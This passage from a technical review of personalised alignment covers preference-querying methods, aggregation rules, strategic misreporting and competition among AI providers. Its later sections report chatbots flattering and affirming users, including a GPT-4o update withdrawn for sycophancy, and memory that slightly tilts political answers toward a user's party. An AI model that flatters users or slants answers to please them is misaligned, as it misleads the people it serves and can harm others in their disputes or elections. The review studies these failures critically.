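s = q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p².

When the simulator gives the first response a 90% chance and the other models give it 30%, s is 0.57. When they also give it 90%, s is 0.09. WAPA selects one comparison at a time, always the one that would raise the estimated J most, and updates that person's estimated utility before selecting the next. The gain is approximately

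(s/M)·w_i·(U_i + 0.5)^(ρ−1).

With ρ = −5, an answer from someone with a utility of 0.75 is worth about 1.6 times as much as an equally informative answer from someone with a utility of 0.85. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step selection finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective. The proof relies on each answer changing only one person's utility, and on each further answer from the same person adding less than the one before.

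The researchers tested WAPA with a budget that covers 20% of comparisons. The table shows utility in percent, averaged over four collections of simulated people. Labelling every comparison 50/50 would score 75. The chosen group is a random tenth of the people, and in one version the researchers doubled this group's weights.

| How the questions were chosen | Everyone | Worst-off tenth | Chosen group |
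|---|---|---|---|
| No human answers | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| At random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| By disagreement among the three other models | 87.1 | 83.6 | 86.9 |
| WAPA, ρ = 1, equal weights | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| WAPA, ρ = −5, double weight on chosen group | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| Best possible choice for average utility | 96.6 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Without human answers, the labels for the worst-off tenth were barely better than chance. WAPA raised this group's utility by about 10 points, twice as much as random questions did. Nearly all of this gain came from finding the simulator's errors. Giving priority to the badly off by lowering ρ from 1 to −5, with equal weights, added only 0.1 to 0.3 points for the worst-off tenth. Doubling a chosen group's weight at ρ = 1 helped that group by 9 to 10 points, but left fewer questions for everyone else and lowered utility for the worst-off.

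To test whether better labels lead to better behaviour, Ding and colleagues trained policies on the labels with DPO and measured how well each policy's implicit reward predicted new choices. A policy trained with WAPA's 20% of true labels achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement expected from a full set, and 72% to 105% of the improvement for the worst-off tenth. In absolute terms, WAPA beat the strongest rival by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and 0.7 to 1.3 points for the worst-off tenth.

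The choice of priorities hardly mattered after training. In the two collections where the priorities varied, no measure changed by more than 0.13 points for people in the training data. Developers therefore can't assume that giving a group priority when collecting answers will make the trained model serve that group noticeably better.

WAPA also fails in a case where a minority may need it most. Suppose all four language models give a 90% chance that a person prefers the first response, but the person prefers the second. WAPA estimates the error as 0.09 when it is actually 0.81, so it is unlikely to ask the person. People whose preferences every model gets wrong in the same way will get few questions.

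*Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, a 2026 study of AI systems that write personalised research reports, tested four language models on predicting which outputs real users had disliked. The models had the same context as the users, plus six examples, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

### Accuracy, supervision and welfare

These methods try to improve different things for the people they count as badly served.

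| Method | What it tries to improve | Whom it counts as badly served | Users in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAFO | Reward-model accuracy | Groups with rare preferences | Simulated |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reward-model loss after adaptation | Users with the highest loss in training | Real |
| P-GenRM | Average accuracy, then checked by cluster | Clusters with low accuracy | Real |
| WAPA | Accuracy of training labels | People whose simulated answers are least accurate | Simulated for policies; survey answers also used for labels |

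None of them measures how much a person benefits. Two users can each have a reward model that is 75% accurate, but the errors may give one a slightly wrong tone and the other an explanation they can't follow. WAPA uses a formula from welfare economics but applies it to label accuracy. In its one test with human judges, 13 raters ranked the policy trained with WAPA about level with the one trained on all true labels, but they were comparing responses written for fictional profiles rather than for themselves.

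The larger gains come from simulated users. PAFO raised accuracy for simulated minorities by about 5 points over P-RLHF, whereas emphasising hard-to-learn users in PRISM, which has real users, gained less than 1 point for the worst-served tenth. Simulated minorities have clear, consistent preferences, but a real person with a low score may have unusual preferences, have answered carelessly or have been unlucky in a short test. Asking some questions twice would help to distinguish these explanations.

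## Whether accurate models of every user would serve the whole population

Even if every user had an accurate reward model and a policy that acted on it well, some outputs would still go to everybody at once. Answers tailored to one person could still harm another, and people would still sometimes choose answers that do them little good. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, make the general point that predicting what each user prefers doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population.

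### One output for everyone

A chatbot needs default behaviour for people who have given it little or no feedback. A government or company may also use a language model to write a notice that everyone will read. Suppose there are three groups, each with a perfectly accurate reward model, and all three must receive the same text, chosen from three options. The values in the table are invented.

| Group | Share of people | Text A | Text B | Text C |
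|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Second | 35% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 20% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Average over everyone | | 4.9 | 6.65 | 5 |
| Worst-off group | | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins with 45% of the vote. B has the highest average value. C has the highest value for its worst-off group, the criterion MaxMin-RLHF uses. The values are already exact, so more data about these people's preferences over the texts would not settle which rule to use.

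Head-to-head votes don't settle which text to choose either. A beats B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 55%, so every text loses to one of the others.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, makes the choice of rule explicit by having per-user reward models vote as a jury. A language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman compares four voting rules, which give different results for the texts above. Plurality voting counts only first choices and picks A. Instant run-off voting also picks A, because it eliminates C and transfers C's votes to A. The Borda count picks B, and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, produces a three-way tie.

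Freedman tested the jury on simulated annotators with values typical of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Both the voting rule and the jury's make-up could change the outcome substantially. People can inspect and replace a jury's voting rule, whereas a pooled reward model follows the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

The worst-case rule also depends on the zero point of each group's rewards, which comparisons can't determine. If each group's least favourite text counts as 0, every text scores 0 for one of the groups, and the rule can't choose between them. B still has the highest average, because moving a group's zero point changes all three averages by the same amount. But if each group's favourite text also counts as 1, A and B tie with an average of 0.53, even though none of these changes alters anyone's ranking of the texts.

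A public text can sometimes avoid the choice by presenting several views, an aim that researchers call Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A text could present the cases for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and no change. The writer must still decide how much space to give each view, and presenting several views doesn't help with defaults such as tone or length. Only four of the 29 works that met the survey's strictest criteria pursued Overton pluralism.

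### Personalisation and aggregation as separate answers

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats personalisation and aggregation as two separate ways to handle disagreement. With personalisation, each person or cluster of similar people gets its own policy. With aggregation, the developer estimates everyone's rewards, combines them into one reward and trains a single policy on it.

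Their method for individuals uses reward features and user weights. Suppose N users supply n comparisons each, and k features can express everyone's preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward a user loses by getting the learned policy instead of the best one is at most about

√(k·S/(N·n) + k/n),

where S grows with the number of different reward models that training could choose from. As in the limit for PAL, the first term is the error in the shared features and the second is the error in the user's own weights. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than about √(k/n) in the hardest cases. The same kind of limit applies to a new user who wasn't in the training data.

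Barreto and colleagues limited the average error over users, but this limit holds for every user in the training data, including minority users. The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of response a good policy would produce. It also assumes that users' weights spread fairly evenly over all the features, which is a stronger version of Kang's diversity condition. The guarantee therefore weakens when few people care about a feature.

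Training a policy for each cluster takes less compute than training one for each user. Using more clusters fits their members better but leaves less data for each cluster. The limit that Park and colleagues derive for clusters also shrinks more slowly as people supply more comparisons.

For aggregation, they use a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. If r_1 to r_N are the rewards that N people get from a response, the combined reward is

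R = (1/α)·log[(exp(α·r_1) + … + exp(α·r_N))/N],

or simply the average if α = 0. As α becomes very negative, R approaches the reward of the worst-off person. As α becomes very large, it approaches the reward of the best-off person. Applied to the three groups above, the formula gives these results.

| α | Text A | Text B | Text C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 5.00 | C |
| 0 | 4.90 | 6.65 | 5.00 | B |
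| 1 | 9.20 | 9.01 | 5.00 | A |

The choice switches from B to C at about α = −0.22, so even a modest concern for the worst-off changes the result.

Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory. Under one of them, the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one shouldn't make the outcome worse. As usually defined, the principle excludes positive values of α but allows zero and every negative value, so it permits both B and C in the example.

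The guarantee for aggregation has the same form as the one for individuals. With enough data, the trained policy comes close to the best policy for whichever α the developer chose, so the guarantee is not a reason to prefer one α over another.

The experiments tested personalisation more fully than aggregation. On data from five Reddit annotators, personalised reward models were more accurate than a pooled one. For aggregation, the researchers combined rewards for a summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence, and published sample summaries for five values of α. They didn't test how well any value of α served people who wanted different things.

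### When people gain by misreporting

If everyone must share one output, people have a reason to misreport their preferences. A user with a personal policy has much less reason to, because false answers mainly worsen that user's own service.

Park and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which labellers divide 100% between two answers according to how strongly they favour each. All but one give the first answer 20% and the second 80%. The remaining labeller gives them 60% and 40%. The worst-case rule takes the lowest figure anyone gives each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales the two to add up to 100%, giving 33% for the first answer and 67% for the second.

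If the dissenter claims to favour the first answer by 87% to 13%, the lowest figures for the two answers become 20% and 13%. Rescaling these gives 60% to 40%, which is what the dissenter wanted. This works no matter how many people are on the other side, because the rule uses only the lowest figure reported for each answer.

Their remedy, adapted from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in auction theory, is to charge each labeller for the harm that labeller's report does to the others. The combined answer is the one with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. A labeller's charge is the total distance of the others' reports from that answer, minus the smallest total the others could have had without that labeller.

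Suppose two of three labellers give the first answer 0.2 and the third gives it 0.6. If distance means the squared difference, the combined value is the average of the three reports.

| Third labeller's report | Combined answer | Distance from true view | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

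Exaggerating brings the answer closer to the third labeller's view, but it raises the charge by more than the labeller gains. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report, assuming that labellers weigh the charge against the answer's distance from their own view in this way.

They suggest that a government could collect such charges as a tax, or that a company could adjust its labellers' pay. But the charges fall most heavily on people with unusual views, so a developer who used this scheme to treat minorities fairly would be charging those same minorities the most. In the example, the honest dissenter pays four times as much as each of the other two.

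Pooled training has a similar weakness. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if people's choices are probabilistic, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, anyone can gain by answering more decisively than they feel. Someone who slightly prefers brief answers would do better to choose the brief one every time. If everyone already answers with perfect consistency, nobody can exaggerate, and answering honestly is the best strategy.

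### How one annotator's participation affects others

Even honest annotators affect each other when they share a model. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure this with participation externalities. (An externality is a cost or benefit that one person's action brings to somebody else.) The participation externality of annotator n on annotator m is

Γ(n,m) = U_m(model trained with n's data) − U_m(model trained without n's data),

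where U_m is how much better the model's choices are for m than picking between two responses at random.

The same calculation works for groups. In the three-group example, if the rule is first choices or the highest average, the same text wins with or without the third group. Of these rules, only the worst-case rule, which protects the third group, lets its participation make the others worse off. Under that rule, the first two groups on their own would get B, worth 7 and 10 to them. Including the third group changes the choice to C, which is worth 2 less to the first group, 5 less to the second and 5 more to the third.

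Wojtowicz and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Community Alignment dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India contributed a median of 67 comparisons each. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 who had given at least 20 responses, fitted each person's weights on 15 interpretable features, and then calculated how well a single model would serve everyone under different rules.

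Three of the rules were maximising average benefit, ordinary pooled training, and a lottery in which a randomly chosen annotator decides each response. Under all three, benefits varied widely between annotators and were negative for some, who would have been better served by responses chosen at random. The lottery gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, but its average benefit was 26% below the highest possible.

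A fourth rule maximises the average benefit without letting anyone fall below a set floor. It protected the people who would otherwise have lost out, but raising the floor lowered the average benefit. Most of this reduction came from protecting a small number of annotators who would otherwise have been below the floor. Removing one of them from the data could let the model move back towards what everyone else wanted.

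This problem arises because 2,387 people have to share one model. The annotators were judging responses in their own conversations, so separate policies could have given them different answers. One person's data would then affect others mainly through the shared reward features.

The estimates for particular people are also rough. When the researchers calculated the externalities separately from two random halves of each annotator's comparisons, the results correlated at only 0.39. They also inferred benefits from the fitted weights instead of asking people how well the model served them. With an average of 57 comparisons per person and 15 weights to fit, errors could make some people look worse served than they are. This doubt is strengthened because Eldagla and colleagues found no useful personal weights in the same dataset, although they used different features.

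### Answers that affect other people

Separate policies avoid the need for a common answer, but an answer that suits the person who asked can still be bad for others. Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led the work on PRISM, and three co-authors argued for societal limits on personalisation in the 2023 paper *Personalisation within Bounds*. They accept that a single model can't represent everyone's values, and that annotators and companies shouldn't decide for everybody what counts as a good answer. But they list risks that no individual user has reason to take into account, such as political polarisation and malicious use.

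The proposal has three levels. National or international law sets limits that nobody can switch off. The organisation that offers a model can add restrictions, and users personalise the model within both sets of limits. A user could then choose a blunt tone or a conservative outlook but could not get instructions for fraud.

Gârbacea's distinction between matters of style and harm to third parties leads to similar limits. People also disagree about where those limits should lie, and a single decision must again apply to everyone, so that decision needs an aggregation rule.

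Limits of this kind work best when a single answer is clearly harmful. Political information is harder, because a slight slant may be harmless in one answer but could divide voters if repeated in millions. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) describes its audit of such slant. In the last four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races.

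A browser extension sent the same political questions through each participant's ChatGPT account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats mattered because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not told whether memory was on.

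Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The evidence that memory changed the slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it moved answers towards the participant's party (p < 0.05).

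The audit found almost no open partisanship. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and the answers' tone and sources didn't differ substantially. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, which would make it hard for a user to notice.

CITP describes the analysis as preliminary. The audit may underestimate the effect, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But a shift of a tenth of a point is small, and the audit measured the answers, not their effect on anyone's opinions or vote. It also tested ChatGPT's memory rather than a per-user reward model. Still, if a user likes answers that favour their own party, an accurate reward model will score those answers higher, and developers who check only its accuracy will see nothing wrong.

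Arguing with users may reduce polarisation. *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots opposed each participant's most polarised political views. The participants' positions on those issues became less polarised. A system that optimises for what each person likes to read might rarely challenge their views in this way.

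Private advice can affect other people too. Daniel (2026), in *AI affirms our own viewpoints and harms willingness to resolve conflict*, reports on a Stanford-led study which found that chatbots validate people's feelings and opinions more than other people might, and that this makes users less willing to resolve conflicts. This also harms the other person in the dispute, who did not use the chatbot.

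### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

The users themselves may also be worse off. Hall and Hart tested this in an experiment with 438 people, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean-language article (Lee, 2026), describes the design and results. Each participant picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the participant's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default settings.

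People who talked to the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one reported learning more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had similar effects to the affirming one.

These results concern one conversation on one subject. Lee points out that the experiment measured how much people felt they had learned and how fully they engaged, not whether they made better decisions. Someone in distress may need comfort more than an argument.

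Still, the results raise a problem for any method that learns from preference comparisons. With a weak KL penalty, policy training turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour, so even an accurate model of a user's mild preference for being agreed with can produce a policy that almost always agrees.

Lee describes a similar case in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said that the new signal had weakened an existing one that limited flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update changed one model for everybody, but a per-user reward model trained on such ratings could learn the same tendency from each user separately.

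Developers can reduce excessive agreement. Lee also describes a 2026 Georgia Tech simulation of users with delusional beliefs, which covered eight language models and 1,280 conversations. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user reduced delusion-affirming answers by 73.8%. But a personalised system might learn to drop such an instruction if users rated the resulting answers lower.

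Asking people a different question might work better. Hall and Hart's participants rated the affirming chatbot higher for enjoyment and the challenging one higher for learning. Existing methods can fit a reward model to either kind of judgement, so developers could ask which answer taught the user more, or ask again a week later. The model would still be personal, but it would describe what the user valued on reflection instead of what they liked at the time. The datasets covered here mostly record immediate choices.

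### Private tastes and competing providers

Many disagreements need none of these remedies. If each of the three groups can read its own text, the first gets A, the second B and the third C. The average value rises to 9, from 6.65 for the best single text. Because every group gets the text it values most, this arrangement is best by first choices, average value and worst case, and nobody has to choose between those rules. This works for matters of style, where one person's answer rarely affects anyone else.

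*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, February 2026) extends the case for personalisation to AI providers that aren't trying to serve their users' interests. It models a market in which each provider wants to influence what users do. For instance, a drug manufacturer might offer doctors an assistant that favours its own products. Each provider first commits to a way of conversing with users. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to its AI model and makes a decision.

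The researchers compare two versions of this market. In the personalised version, a provider can commit to a different way of talking with each user. In the anonymous version, it must treat all users alike, as the developer of an openly downloadable model does.

Their main condition, weak market alignment, requires each provider's objective to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Each user's interests must also match some weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user, with no negative weights. Suppose one drug company wants patients to do well but also gains when doctors prescribe drug X. A second company also wants patients to do well but loses an equal amount from those prescriptions, because it sells a rival drug. The average of the two objectives is exactly the patients' interest, although neither objective matches it alone.

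If this condition holds, every stable outcome of the personalised market serves each user almost as well as a perfectly aligned provider would if it knew only what all the real providers know. Suppose a user gets worse service than that. The user's benefit is a combination of the providers' objectives with no negative weights, so better service for the user must also advance at least one provider's objective. That provider can gain by offering the better service and winning the user, so the outcome is not stable.

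The argument can fail in the anonymous market, because an offer that wins one user also changes what every other user does. A provider may withhold useful information from everybody to avoid a result it dislikes for a few. Collina and colleagues construct an example with a stable outcome in which the providers tell users almost nothing of value. The anonymous market does work under some further assumptions and a stronger condition, which requires the objectives of some providers to be combinations of the users' interests. But this may no longer hold if one new user with different interests arrives, whereas in the personalised market the original users keep their guarantee.

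The assumptions exclude two of the difficulties discussed above. One assumption is that a user's benefit depends only on that user's own decision and the facts of the situation, so nobody gains or loses from the answers that others receive. Another is that users know their own interests and choose the best provider, questions and decision. A user who returns to a flattering chatbot because it is pleasant breaks this second assumption, and competition could then reward the provider that flatters most.

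In the model, providers can also tailor their service to each user from the start, and users can choose freely between providers. In practice, a chatbot that has learned someone's tastes over months has an advantage over a rival that starts from nothing. Methods that need only a few answers from each user would reduce this advantage and bring real markets closer to the model.

Collina and colleagues checked their conditions with OpinionQA, a set of public opinion survey questions, using demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Combinations of the models' objectives matched the groups' interests well, and the match improved as the number of models grew, though some groups remained harder to match than others. Errors were about 40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. The weaker condition is therefore plausible for survey opinions, but the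 test didn't involve real providers competing for users.
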